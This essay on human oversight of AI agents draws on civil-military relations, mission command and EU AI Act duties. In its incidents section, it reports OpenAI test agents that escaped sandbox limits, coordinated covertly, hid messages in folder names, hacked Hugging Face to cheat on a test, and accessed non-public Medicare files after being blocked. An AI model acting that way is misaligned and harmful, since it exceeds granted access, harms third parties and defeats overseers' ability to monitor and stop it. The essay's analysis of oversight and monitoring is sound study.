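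In January 1941, Churchill received a report of an exercise in which a simulated German invasion of Britain had gone well for the Germans. He asked how many ships and aircraft they were assumed to have, what losses were assumed and where they had got their fuel. The war cabinet was about to decide whether to send tanks to North Africa or keep them at home, so it mattered whether the exercise had been realistic.

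Churchill could ask these questions without knowing how to repel an invasion because he was checking the assumptions behind a conclusion, which a layperson can often do. Similarly, the framer can ask which document shows that a deposit was income even if she doesn't know the tax rules that apply to it.

Ashbrook Center's *It is Always Right to Probe* describes Cohen's term for the relationship between civilian leaders and military commanders, "an unequal dialogue". Both sides speak bluntly, and the civilian has the unquestioned final say. Speaking bluntly matters as much as asking questions. Cohen recounts that when the head of the Royal Air Force apologised for shouting at Churchill, Churchill replied that in war you don't have to be nice, only right.

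AI agents may be more likely than military subordinates to abandon correct answers when questioned. Suppose an agent has 18 of a tax return's 20 uncertain lines right, and the framer asks "Are you sure?" about every line. If the agent takes her doubt as a hint, changes three correct answers and fixes one wrong one, it finishes with 16 right, even though she never gave an order. Asking for a source is safer because it doesn't imply that the answer should change. Questions can also use up time the agent needs, as they did for one designer in Ma and colleagues' study.

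Some of Cohen's examples involve less technical judgement than they appear to. Churchill had to decide whether British bombers should use "Window", a material that confused enemy radar. The bomber commanders wanted it to reduce their losses over Germany. The air-defence commanders feared that the Germans would copy it and attack British cities. This was a choice between risks to different groups of people, and therefore largely a question of ends. Churchill had good reason to decide it, but the case isn't evidence that a layperson can improve on experts' choice of means.

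Cohen also studied only four leaders, all of whom won. His interviewer, Margaret Warner, pointed out that he could have hand-picked four brilliant men, and asked what a country should do without one. Cohen answered that Lincoln's great strength was the common sense to ask basic questions, such as what the army was trying to do and how, and that an average politician could do the same. That may be true, but his sample can't show how often such questioning helps. Hitler also took a close interest in his battalions, and he lost. A fair test would compare leaders who intervened a lot with those who didn't, and would include leaders who lost.

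The wars that people cite against civilian interference are no clearer. Cohen disputes the common view that the United States lost in Vietnam because politicians meddled and won the Gulf War because they stayed out. He says civilians tightly controlled the bombing of North Vietnam but gave General William Westmoreland a free hand in the South for four years. He thinks the generals had the main say in when to end the Gulf War, and that it ended too early. Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* cites Feaver's finding that American civilians habitually intruded into military matters during the Cold War. If so, Huntington's hands-off arrangement can't explain why the United States won it, though the intrusions may not explain it either.

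The distinction between asking and ordering is useful even if the history is inconclusive. In terms of the override formula, a question can help the overseer find errors without overturning correct decisions, as long as the expert doesn't back down without good reason.

### Mission command

Armies use mission command to limit interference from above. A superior states the intention, provides resources and sets constraints, and the subordinate decides how to achieve the result, according to The Forge's *Mission Command Unfinished Business*. The Prussians developed the idea after Napoleon defeated them. Australian Army Research Centre's *Auftragstaktik Mission Command* explains that the *Auftrag* in its German name is the purpose, which answers "What should one do?"

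The framer could write her instructions in the same form. Her intention might be to file an accurate return on time and pay no more than the law requires, but to give up savings below $500 if they make an audit noticeably more likely. Her resources would be the bank statements, invoices and last year's return. As constraints, she might forbid the agent to put customers' names into a web search or to submit anything without her consent. None of this requires tax knowledge. Her earlier instruction to count every deposit as income specified how the agent should do its job, and was wrong.

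Several writers have applied mission command to AI. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a commander who sends an uncrewed ground vehicle on a task that would otherwise risk a soldier's life. She tells it how much risk to accept and which events to report, and it handles the details. Because the example is invented, it illustrates how the arrangement is meant to work but doesn't test it.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) similarly distinguishes command, which sets the intent and the starting conditions, from control, which adjusts them as events unfold. It also notes that an agent can gain authority no one granted it, because by choosing which sources to consult it determines what information its commander has to reason with. If the framer's agent reads the bank statements but not the loan agreement, it has already influenced her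 decision about the $12,000 deposit.

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that a superior should keep central control only of the intent. *Stop Telling Professionals How to Do Their Job*, a blog post on the site of Scrum.org, which trains software teams, similarly criticises highly prescriptive prompts for AI agents. It argues that people tend to prescribe a method when they haven't made their intent clear.

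This advice may be too general, since the cell-by-cell repairs in Han and colleagues' tax study helped a weaker model but seem to have hampered a stronger one. *Auftragstaktik in one simple diagram* similarly says that a superior should consider whether a subordinate has the skill and character for the mission before deciding how much latitude to give. Ben Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, calls mission command "a management of trust" in C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019).

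Even armies find it hard to give up control. According to NDU Press (2020), most professionals in the US services accept mission command as the right approach for the Army, but critics say the Army's practice falls short of the German original and should be more decentralised. If trained officers struggle to let other trained officers choose their methods, a layperson overseeing an AI agent may struggle more, because she is less able to judge whether her trust is justified.

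### Shared training

Mission command depends on superiors and subordinates understanding each other's work. The classic German system trained every commander to operate two levels above his own post. A captain who received a two-line order could work out what his colonel was trying to do, and the colonel had a good idea of what a captain could manage.

Civilian leaders and generals have much less in common than commanders and their subordinates do. Feaver and Kohn describe politicians who want several options and officers who want one clear objective, with each side using jargon the other can't follow. But they live in the same society and can meet repeatedly to sort out misunderstandings.

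The knowledge the framer and her agent have in common is patchier than what a colonel shares with subordinates. The agent has learned from far more writing about tax, small businesses and picture frames than she could read in a lifetime. But it hasn't met her customers or seen her spare room, and it can't know that she lost sleep for a month over an audit ten years ago. A human bookkeeper who had worked with her since then would know without being told. The framer therefore has to state more of her intent than a colonel would, and she may not realise which parts she has left out.

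This makes it risky to copy mission command's classic rule that a subordinate may depart from an explicit order if circumstances have changed and the superior's purpose now requires something else. A captain can do this fairly safely because he has learned to think as his colonel does. An AI agent with an incomplete picture of its principal's goals may disobey for the wrong reasons, as some of the robots did in Milli and colleagues' simulations. The framer would do better to leave the method to the agent but have it ask before it crosses any limit she has set. A tax agent can nearly always send a message and ask, even though a captain under fire may be unable to reach his colonel.

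### Authority and responsibility

An elected leader directs the army on behalf of voters, who are the ultimate principals and can replace him. His right to be wrong depends on this accountability. The framer answers to nobody for most of her choices because the money is hers. A wealth manager who oversees an AI system for a client is more like the elected leader. He can't defend overruling sound advice by claiming a right to be wrong with the client's savings.

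Civilian control is meant to stop an army from taking power as well as to win wars. Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes Feaver's view that democratic theory puts civilians rightfully in charge "even when civilians are less expert". A country might therefore accept some military losses to keep its generals obedient. The framer has much less reason to accept a worse tax return for the sake of controlling her agent, although that would change if the agent could move large sums or act outside her accounts.

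Responsibility is harder to divide with an AI agent than with a general. Tomašev and colleagues define intelligent delegation as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. A general can accept all three and can face a court for carrying out an illegal order. The framer can give an agent authority to fill in her return, but she still signs it and is responsible for it. She therefore has a reason to check lines that she would leave to an accountant who shared the liability, even though being responsible doesn't make her any better at judging them.

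### Obedience, refusal and punishment

An American officer must carry out lawful orders he considers unwise and refuse illegal ones. The former secretaries and chairmen say that civilians should first give officers ample opportunity to express their doubts. They also say that officers help by asking for clarification, describing the indirect effects of an order and suggesting alternatives. An AI agent could do the same, for example by asking the framer whether she means to count her bank loan as income.

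Officers and AI agents obey for different reasons. An officer has sworn an oath, knows the law and has absorbed his profession's standards. An agent complies or refuses mostly because of its training, and the user may learn its limits only by running into them. Huntington's remedy for absurd orders would be hard to apply to agents because he relied on professional standards to identify such orders. The framer has no comparable way to tell whether an agent that disobeys her is applying sound tax law or has made a mistake.

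An officer's protest is also better evidence of serious concern than an agent's. A general who offers to resign over a plan is risking his career, so a sensible politician will assume he is serious. An AI agent risks nothing by objecting. Its objection to a $20 receipt may look much like its objection to a $12,000 loan, so the framer needs the agent to say how much money is at stake and what evidence it has. She can then take the more important warnings seriously without judging the agent's sincerity.

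Punishment is another difference. In *Armed Servants*, Feaver (2005) treats civilians as principals and soldiers as their agents, and argues that whether soldiers obey depends partly on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. Civilians can dismiss a general, and the US Senate can refuse to confirm an officer's promotion. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that it is unclear how anyone could apply financial penalties or social sanctions to an AI agent. Close monitoring may not make up for this, because agents can work too fast and on too large a scale for a person to follow.

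After an AI agent makes a mistake, its user can restrict its access or switch to another agent, and its developer can retrain it. These measures can prevent a repeat, but they don't necessarily deter the agent beforehand as the prospect of a court martial might deter an officer. The user therefore has more reason than a commander to limit in advance what the agent can do, for instance by not letting it make payments.

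### Track records and second attempts

A colonel may have watched a captain for years, in exercises and perhaps in combat. A president appointing a general can read his record and ask his colleagues about him. But even a distinguished general may have fought only one or two wars, in quite different conditions.

An AI agent's record can be much longer than a general's, because people can test the same version on thousands of tasks. The framer still has to find results for work like hers, and her own experience is little help. If an agent has handled 100 similar jobs without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. She files one return a year, so she would need a century to collect that many results. Her agent may also run on a new model by next spring, and last year's results would then be those of a different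 subordinate. But thousands of users may be working with the same version, so a developer that pooled their results could give her a better record than any president has of his generals.

Stopping an AI agent usually does less harm than stopping an army. An army that halts in the middle of a river crossing may lose the battle, and an order to turn round can do more damage than following either the old plan or the new one from the start. Much of the harm from civilian interference in war comes from changes of this kind. Feaver and Kohn say that civilians prefer to decide late and keep the option to reverse course, while officers want an early decision so that they have time to prepare. The framer can mostly decide late and change her mind without doing such harm. If she pauses her tax agent for a week in February, she loses a week, but the draft return is still there when she comes back.

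This advantage ends when the agent acts on the outside world. Nobody can unsend an email to a customer, and a payment may be difficult to recover. The uncrewed vehicle in *Meaningful Human Command* can't simply stop in the middle of a dangerous task. Pausing doesn't undo harm that has already happened, and a fast agent may do a lot before anyone pauses it.

An overseer can also have an agent try both sides of a disagreement, whereas Lincoln could not fight the same battle once with his plan and once with his general's. The framer can have the agent prepare one tax return according to her instructions and another using its own judgement, then compare them line by line. She may not know which is right, but if they differ on three lines and by $400, she can ask an accountant about those lines instead of the whole return.

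## Incidents and laws: the case for keeping the power to stop an agent

Most of the evidence so far measures how well agents do ordinary tasks, where a non-expert often gets the best results by leaving a good agent alone. But an average score can miss rare, severe harm, and it doesn't account for the principal's right to decide what an agent does on her behalf. Either concern could justify keeping the power to stop an agent, even if using it usually makes the work worse.

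### What average scores leave out

Suppose, using invented figures, that one task in 10,000 ends in a disaster that costs a company $2 million, an average of $200 per task. If an overseer stops half of the disasters, she saves $100 per task. Her mistaken interventions cost $50 per task, so the company still gains $50 per task by keeping her. But a trial of 500 tasks would have a 95% chance of containing no disaster, so it would probably show only the loss of $50 per task.

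The same reasoning can justify almost any amount of interference if someone imagines a large enough disaster. But if the overseer stopped only a fifth of the disasters, she would save the company $40 per task and cost it $50, so it would do better without her.

Some of the harm may fall on people who never chose to use the agent. An agent could damage someone else's business while meeting its principal's goals.

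The principal's right to decide matters even when there is no danger. Feaver's "right to be wrong" would let the framer stop her tax agent halfway through a return and hire an accountant, even if the accountant did worse. But it wouldn't give her the right to let the agent harm other people, who may depend on her to stop it.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both limits, shared information on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports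 findings from METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The break-in did not raise the agents' scores, so anyone who looked only at the average score would have seen no sign of the attack. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring also checked how they had found it. The agents also persisted with tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board.

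A few weeks earlier, on 19 June Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal holds aggregated figures and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The Australian government still considered the breach serious.

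Both incidents happened in internal tests, where the agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the hacking test could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the public ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. This is the company's own figure from a single test, but it suggests that the framer's tax agent is much less likely than the tested agents to break into anything. However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The incidents are good evidence that agents can cause serious harm that nobody asked for, but they don't show how often this happens in everyday use.

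### Recognising that an agent is out of bounds

A person may not need expertise in an agent's task to see that the agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, didn't need to know anything about health statistics to say that the portal's blocks had told the agent "no" and that it "didn't accept no for an answer". Fortune (2026) reports that moderators of a German wiki began deleting pages that AI agents had posted there in June. They could see that the pages didn't belong on their site, whatever the agents were working on. Even some of the agents in the July attack described it as hacking and declined to take part.

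However, Albanese was judging a summary prepared by specialists. A layperson may understand that an agent must not enter other people's systems and still not recognise when one does, because in the raw records a break-in may look like any other series of commands. During the July attack, agents hid messages in folder names. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, says that security staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, took until 15 September to confirm a weakness that OpenAI had reported on 10 September.

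A layperson overseeing an agent also needs to know what it is allowed to do. OpenAI had asked its agents to attack software, so an attack alone was not a sign of trouble. She would have had to check whose software it was. Without knowing this, she might have stopped a legitimate test because it looked like a crime, which would have done little harm. But she might also have got used to seeing attacks and let the real one pass.

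Even officials can find the boundary between authorised and unauthorised access unclear. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* says officials described the agent's contact with three other government websites as authorised access to public information. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* names the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare as one of the three. Yet according to Information Age, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from that institute before it turned to Medicare.

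People can also see an obvious danger and do nothing. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road, according to a Financial Times column that The Straits Times republished as *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. They needed no engineering knowledge to know that the car should avoid the object, but they may have assumed that it would brake. An overseer therefore needs to know what an agent can fail to do, even when she can easily judge what it should do.

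### Noticing in time

A stop button is useless if nobody notices in time that it is needed. In both incidents, OpenAI found out after the break-in:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 20 July | by 12 August |
| OpenAI notified the organisation | by 21 July | 10 September |

Stopping the agents was still worthwhile in the Hugging Face case, because they were active until OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July. By then, they had also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. The Medicare breach happened at around 4 to 5 a.m., so stopping it would probably have required someone to be watching at the time. OpenAI found it only later, when it reviewed billions of test and training runs. By August, the company could report the weakness for Services Australia to repair, but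 it could no longer prevent the access.

A warning sign helps only if it reaches someone who understands it and can act. One OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. Security staff closed one route, rebuilt the affected system and let the tests resume, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The wiki's moderators knew something was wrong but could only delete pages. Fortune says the agents' activity there stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which outside researchers took as a sign that the company had shut the agents down.

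No person could have read all of the agents' messages as they appeared, so early detection would have required software. OpenAI has programs that monitor the reasoning its models write out as they work, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. The monitor may still miss a different kind of attack.

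OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes the overseer's job easier because she no longer has to prove that something is wrong before she acts. Suppose 99 out of 100 such alerts are false and each stops testing for an hour. The company then loses 99 hours of testing for every real attack it interrupts, which seems worthwhile. The tradeoff would be worse for a system that helps run a hospital, where an hour's pause could itself do harm. OpenAI ultimately wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically, without a human decision.

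The framer could use the same idea without understanding her agent's work. She could have her bank hold any payment above $500 until she approves it, so the agent can't complete a large one while she is asleep.

### The EU's oversight duties

The European Union's AI Act sets rules, including human oversight, for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules would therefore be more relevant to a European bank deciding whether to lend the framer money than to her own tax agent.

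European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on design. The company that provides a high-risk system must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency known as automation bias
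- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Under Article 14, oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Improving the system's accuracy is not a stated aim, so a law like this could achieve its purpose even if average performance fell. But bad overrides can violate rights too. For example, a bank employee who overrules a sound decision to lend may be discriminating against the applicant. The article includes a warning to overseers about relying on the system too much, but none about relying on it too little.

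For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if the requirement would be disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use high-risk systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. OpenAI could find the Medicare access almost two months later only because it still had records to search, though a log won't stop anything by itself.

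These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as those used in hiring, but the law firm CMS says that late standards and guidance, and slow progress in setting up national authorities, led the EU to delay them. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
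| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by listed EU product laws | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market or in service by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so a private employer could keep using an older hiring system for years without meeting these duties. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

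Articles 14 and 26 would probably not have prevented either of the 2026 incidents, because both happened during a developer's internal tests. Other laws may be more relevant. Jose and Thomas quote the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who argues that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws, such as those against unauthorised intrusion into computer systems.

### Whether people can do what the rules require

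Green criticised rules of this kind before AI agents were common, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 40 policies that required people to oversee algorithms and found that they assumed people could do this, although the evidence suggested they could not. He also argued that such policies help vendors and government agencies avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do.

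Later studies of AI support much of the first criticism. Most physicians in the heart-sound trial didn't notice without prompting that the AI had got worse, and novices supervising agents often approve work they haven't checked. Lack of time can make this worse. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green on overseers with tight schedules and many cases to review. Without a break, an official with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each.

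Article 26 partly answers Green by requiring competence, training and support. But it doesn't specify whether competence means knowing the AI system, knowing the subject, or both. An organisation can also appoint an overseer without checking whether she catches errors. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, says that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

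Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead. The agency could gather evidence about its oversight by testing its overseers on a mix of correct and incorrect decisions, though the test would reveal less about how they would handle disasters too rare or unfamiliar to include.

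### Accountability without better accuracy

Someone who can't control a system may be blamed when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, summarises Elish's idea that people can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

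A non-expert overseer could easily end up in this position. Suppose a bank asks a clerk to approve 200 automated loan decisions a day. The system starts rejecting good applicants from one district, and she doesn't notice. The bank can say that a person approved every decision, although it gave her neither the time nor the training to judge them.

According to the Financial Times column, the illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear absence of control. This is most plausible when the illusion replaces another safeguard. If the bank skips testing its system because it expects the clerk to catch any errors, her presence makes applicants less safe. The illusion does less damage if the bank tests the system just as thoroughly with or without her, though she may add only a little protection.

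One reply to both criticisms is that accountability has value even when oversight doesn't make decisions more accurate. Someone refused a loan may want a person who has to listen to her, explain the decision and correct it if it is wrong. People harmed by a system also need to know who must stop it and tell them what happened. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. For a serious incident, it must inform them immediately. OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach after documenting it, and these duties could shorten such delays.

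This reply works only if the people held accountable had some control over what went wrong. Article 26 places its duties on the deploying organisation, so it does not itself shift blame to the clerk, although her employer might still blame her. Albanese took his complaint about Medicare to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has far more power over the company's safeguards than whoever was running the test.

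Accountability also requires outsiders who can check a company's account of what happened. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

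Holding an overseer accountable can even lead her to interfere more. If the bank disciplines its clerk for every bad loan she approves but never counts the good ones she blocks, she has a reason to refuse whenever she is unsure. The bank would need to count both kinds of mistake, for example by granting a small random sample of the loans she blocked and seeing how many borrowers repay.
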